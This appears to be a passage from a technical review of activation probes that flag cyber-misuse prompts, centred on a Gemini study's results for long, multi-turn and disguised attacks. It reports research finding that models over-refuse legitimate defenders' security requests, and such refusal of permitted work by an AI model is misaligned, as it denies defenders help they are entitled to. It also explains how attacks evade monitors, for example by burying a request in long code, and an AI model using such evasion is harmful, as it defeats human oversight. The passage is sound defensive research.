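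A stated purpose doesn't show that a request is harmless, because users can lie. If every training prompt that mentions authorisation is harmless, the probe may learn to treat the word as a sign of harmlessness, and an attacker can then evade it by typing that word. It is therefore safer to use negatives that differ from attacks in the action requested than negatives that differ only in who the user claims to be.

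### What real defenders ask

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides real examples of these borderline requests. Researchers at Scale AI analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender. A companion article, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), lists typical defensive work: analysing malware, studying exploits, scanning one's own systems for weaknesses and taking apart attackers' tools.

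To train competitors, one student asked for a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. Llama-3.3-70B refused. An attacker could send the same request with a different stated reason or none, so it is a much harder negative than a question about a famous breach.

The study measured how often models refused, not false alarms from probes. Its three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, together refused 12.2% of the prompts. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (43.8%), which means making a system's settings more secure, and malware analysis (34.3%). The models refused no log analysis prompts.

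These rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, this method classed 50% as refusals, while human readers classed 35% as refusals. One of the phrases was "could be used for", which might easily appear in a helpful explanation of malware, so the method may also exaggerate the differences between tasks.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues emphasise this difference, but the figures also imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained any of these words, and that about seven in eight refusals were of prompts with none. A classifier that used only these words and mentions of authorisation predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.83 for one that used a numerical representation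 of the whole prompt. A developer who made hard negatives only by placing dangerous words in innocent sentences would therefore miss most of the requests that the models refused here.

Prompts that mentioned authorisation were refused more often than those that didn't, 21.8% compared with 11.6%. Removing such phrases from the prompts lowered the rate to 13.7%. A probe that reads activations reflecting a coming refusal could inherit this bias.

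Prompts like these would be valuable negatives for a cyber-misuse probe, since the students wrote them under pressure and for their own purposes. But they are all harmless, so if a developer combined them with synthetic attacks, the probe could again separate the classes by style, as in the two-feature example. The developer would also need harmful requests in the same hurried style, including some that falsely claim to come from a defender. Another problem is that the prompts are labeled harmless because they come from the competition, not because of their wording. In ordinary traffic, some users who send the same words will be attackers, and a probe trained to treat those words as harmless will miss them.

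## Long, multi-turn and disguised requests: the Gemini study

The prompts a probe classifies in use can differ from its training examples in form as well as subject. A user may attach a whole codebase to a request, spread the request over several messages or disguise it. Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyber misuse on all three, using prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts. To prepare probes for long prompts, they compared adding long prompts to the training data with changing how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens.

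### Nine kinds of prompt

The table shows how the paper's overview assigns each kind of data. The researchers used the validation data to set each probe's threshold and choose between versions of the same probe.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless: short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless: multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
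| Harmless: long coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Attack: short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack: multi-turn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack: long | No | No | Yes |
| Attack: known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attack: automatically disguised | No | No | Yes |

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. These counts come from an appendix that has no row for hard negatives, although the overview lists them as training data. The 1,206 harmless prompts may include them, or the appendix may have left them out. The appendix also gives validation counts for long prompts and jailbreaks, which, according to the overview, were not used for validation.

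The ordinary harmless prompts combine random chat and coding traffic, with personal details removed, and data from Gemini's own training. The traffic in the training set came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic from another. None of the validation prompts involved coding, while all of the test prompts did. A probe that had only learned what one product's users type would therefore do badly on the test.

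Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks, all under 10,000 tokens, and the short hard negatives. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic, and the attacks among them move from an innocent or ambiguous opening to an openly malicious request.

To make long prompts, the researchers combined a short request with public code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The long attacks came from a separate set of 2,147 harmful requests. The researchers removed 1,711 of these because they matched short training prompts, so a probe could have recognised them from training.

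They made the last two sets from the short test attacks, one by applying a list of known jailbreaks and the other by having Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise the attacks automatically. Disguising a request can accidentally make it harmless, so an automated grader compared the reply to each attack with the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as a success only if its reply was at least as harmful.

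### Fifty, five and two

Each probe needs one threshold for all these kinds of prompt. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on the validation data:

E = Σ wᵢ·eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one set of prompts and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, so one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false alarms on hard negatives. Ordinary prompts get the heaviest weight because real attacks are rare. The weights affect only the choice of threshold and version, because the probes were trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

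Training the same design twice can give different probes, since training starts from random weights. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

### What the probes missed

All the monitors in this table are probes except one, which is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to judge the text.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
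|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

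The attention probe caught 90% of short attacks but only 12% of long ones. Adding long prompts to its training data almost eliminated the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe, which the researchers selected for their later experiments, did nearly as well without training on any long prompts.

The rolling-window probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, and the attention probe with long training prompts missed 1.3%. This difference is too small to show which approach is better. The appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but most of the reported percentages fit a set of 231. In a set of that size, the rolling-window probe missed seven attacks and the attention probe missed about three.

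### Why averaging hides a short attack

An attention probe gives each token two numbers. The value v_j is high if the token looks harmful, and the attention score s_j determines how much the token counts. In the Gemini study, a small neural network transforms each token's activations before the probe computes these numbers. The logit for the whole prompt is a weighted average:

z = Σ exp(s_j)·v_j / Σ exp(s_j)

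Suppose a harmful request takes up 30 tokens, each with a value of 6, and every other token has a value of −2. In a 60-token prompt, a plain mean gives a logit of 2, or a score of 0.88. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request makes up only one token in 30,000, so the mean falls to −1.9997 and the score to 0.12.

Attention helps, but a probe that uses it can still miss harmful tokens in a long prompt. If the harmful tokens have an attention score of 5 and the others have 0, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as another token. In the short prompt, the harmful tokens get 99% of the total weight and the logit is 5.9. In the long prompt, they get only 0.5% and the logit is −1.96. They would need an attention score of about 10.3 to get half the weight in the long prompt, and training on short prompts creates no pressure to learn a score that high.

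The same effect appears if the probe updates its average as it reads:

A_(n+1) = A_n + β·(v_(n+1) − A_n), where β = exp(s_(n+1)) / Σ exp(s_j)

A_n is the average after n tokens, and the sum covers all tokens up to and including the new one. Kramár and colleagues derive this rule to show that an attention probe can run without storing earlier tokens. But the sum keeps growing, so β shrinks, and a harmful token late in a long prompt barely changes the average.

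The rolling-window probe computes the weighted average over 10 tokens at a time and takes the highest result:

v̄_t = Σ exp(s_j)·v_j / Σ exp(s_j), for j from t − 9 to t

z = max over t of v̄_t

In the example, a window entirely within the harmful request averages 6, no matter how much code surrounds the request. The design has ten attention heads, each with its own way of computing s_j and v_j.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose each window has a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

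This happened with a related design, MultiMax, which takes the highest single token value for each attention head and adds up those values. An attention probe that was trained in the usual way and switched to MultiMax only when used caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82%. The rolling-window probe flagged only 1.2%, probably because the other tokens in a window can offset a single high value.

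The mean linear probe could probably have done better, since the researchers had tuned their training settings for larger probes. On a set of public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. Better training might have helped the probe on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, but it would probably have made little difference on the long attacks, where averaging would still hide the request.

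### What the rolling window didn't fix

The new design helped far less with multi-turn attacks. The attention probe missed 36% of them and the rolling-window probe missed 26%. The miss rate for disguised attacks fell only from 43% to 42%. Both probes missed only 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, so some disguises are much easier to detect than others.

A rolling window is unlikely to help much with a disguised request, because most of the prompt may be part of the disguise and the individual tokens look less harmful. If no passage scores high, neither the average nor the maximum will be high. Karne and Doda found something similar when softer wording or a jailbreak template weakened the signal their probes relied on.

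Multi-turn attacks may be hard for a different reason. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harmful and harmless conversations are easier to tell apart from the activations in later turns than in early ones. Removing the conversation history, or compressing the conversation into one message, generally made the two harder to tell apart. A probe is therefore more likely to catch an attack if it reads the whole conversation and scores it again after each message. The Gemini test doesn't show which message would first have triggered a probe.

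Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as the rolling-window probe, so the text contains evidence that the probe didn't use. But part of this advantage comes from flagging more readily. Flash raised false alarms on 14% of the short hard negatives and 20% of the multi-turn ones, compared with 7% and 11% for the probe. The multi-turn rates are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, which would mean 12 false alarms for Flash and 7 for the probe.

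Combining the two monitors worked better than using either alone. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Flash classifies prompts whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. The combination with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that a combination can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But no combination can catch a disguised attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because that prompt is never sent to Flash.

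### More data or a better design

Training on long prompts was expensive mainly because it required moving so much data. With vectors the size of Llama-3.3-70B's, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 16 gigabytes. The full set didn't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, so the researchers had to load it in pieces. They wrote software that made the chips about five times as efficient, but training still cost 22 times as much.

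The rolling-window design avoids that cost, but the researchers still needed long prompts to develop it. They used them to discover that the attention probe failed on long inputs, and they chose the rolling-window probe after seeing its test results. They also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and scored each one on data that included long prompts. The final AlphaEvolve probe, trained on short prompts, missed 4.8% of long attacks. A developer may be able to leave long prompts out of the training set, but still needs them to choose and test a design.

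Long prompts may also be useful for choosing between versions of one design. The attention probe that the researchers kept had an overall test error of 3.5%. Kramár and colleagues report that the best of its 100 versions had an error of 1.8%, lower than the 2.2% of the best rolling-window version. They couldn't identify that version from the validation data, which according to the overview contained no long prompts, and they suggest that a better validation mix might have come closer. Scoring a few hundred long prompts takes much less compute than training on them, so adding some to the validation data would be a natural next experiment. The 1.8% is too optimistic as a forecast, because picking the best version by its test results favours lucky ones, and the attention probe's results varied more.

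The study provides less evidence about adding other kinds of data. In the abstract, the researchers conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and training on diverse data, but they tested only one addition separately, long prompts, and only for the attention probe. They didn't compare training sets with 41 and, say, 1,000 multi-turn attacks, or with and without hard negatives. The 26% miss rate on multi-turn attacks could therefore reflect a shortage of examples, which more data would fix, or a weakness in the design. Even the comparison for long prompts isn't perfectly controlled, since the larger dataset also required smaller training batches and the researchers evaluated that probe separately.

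They also didn't train the rolling-window probe on long prompts, so the study can't show whether the two remedies add up. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, found that they did for a different kind of monitor. The monitor, kNNGuard, has no trained weights. It stores the activations of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples and scores a new prompt by the examples it most resembles. On harmful and harmless prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, its average AUROC on two models was:

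- 0.55 with short stored examples
- 0.72 with longer stored examples
- 0.83 with longer examples and a score for every stretch of 256 tokens, averaging the two highest

Here the better data and the better design each added more than 0.1. However, the harm in these prompts ran through the whole text, and a separate text-based method detected it about equally well from the beginning, middle or end. So the prompts didn't test the problem in the Gemini study, a short request buried in unrelated code.

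Long inputs can also cause errors without any dilution. Ronchetti found that the activations at the end of a prompt shift as it gets longer, so even harmless long prompts no longer resemble harmless short ones. *LongGuard* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two effects. One set of test prompts surrounds a short harmful text with neutral text, so the harmful share shrinks as the prompt grows. A second set repeats the harmful text to reach the same length, keeping the share constant. If a monitor fails only on the first set, dilution is the cause. Kramár and colleagues did not run this control, although the rolling window's success suggests dilution caused most of the attention probe's failures.

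A developer can also improve a probe by ending each input with a short instruction to classify it, without changing the probe's data or how it combines tokens. The instruction is much like the question in the suffix probe of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested this on probes for malicious inputs, including the attention and MultiMax designs, training each probe on the same collections with and without the instruction. On collections left out of training, the instruction raised the average AUROC by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points for the attention probe and by 0.4 to 4.5 for MultiMax, depending on the model.

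### How firm the rankings are

The overall ranking of the monitors depends on the weight given to missed attacks. In an earlier analysis, the researchers set this weight to 1 instead of 5. The rolling-window probe then flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but missed 10% of long attacks, 39% of multi-turn attacks and 70% of disguised ones. Its overall error was 0.9%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.3%. With the final weights, Flash had the lower error, at 2.0% against 2.6% for the probe.

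These overall errors are also hard to interpret, so the separate error rates are a better guide. Applying the published weights to the nine error rates gives about 4.2% for the rolling-window probe, not the reported 2.6%, which means the calculation must include a step that the paper doesn't describe.

The error bars are wide. A probe's error bars show how much its result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while Flash's show the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. In the researchers' resampling, the rolling-window probe beat the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat the final AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. The study therefore gives good evidence that a suitable design helps with these test sets, but almost no evidence about which of the best designs to use.

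Other tasks may favour a different design. On the public classification tasks, where the training and test data came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which studied probes that estimate a model's uncertainty, found that design made little difference to how well they worked on new kinds of data, except that linear probes could be much less robust depending on how they were trained. Those tests covered changes of dataset and task. The largest gain in the Gemini study came from a change in length, which affects the averaging directly.

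He and colleagues tested the rolling-window attention design on conversations about biological and chemical weapons, training every probe in each comparison on the same data. On Anthropic's red-team exchanges and ordinary conversations, its log-space AUROC was 93–97% on three models, and on Gemma 2 it beat every other probe. But on a second set, which mixes forbidden and permitted conversations about biology, it scored only 20% on Llama 3.1, compared with 54% for a softmax probe and 68% for their own design. A likely cause is that a few technical terms dominated the score, a problem He and colleagues found in Anthropic's probe. The main difficulty was not finding a few harmful tokens among a million, since conversations in the second set averaged about 3,000 tokens.

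A probe's performance also depends on where in the model its activations come from. He et al. found that their probe for chemical weapons improved by 7 to 12 percentage points in log-space AUROC when it read the output of one component inside each layer instead of the combined activations that pass between layers. Kramár et al. read a single middle layer and didn't compare this with Anthropic's approach of reading every layer.

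The Gemini probes run only on prompts, so they can't detect harmful help that appears only in the reply. The study also doesn't test whether a rolling window would work on text the model is still generating, which is where Anthropic's probe runs. Kramár and colleagues call probes for model outputs an important direction for future work.
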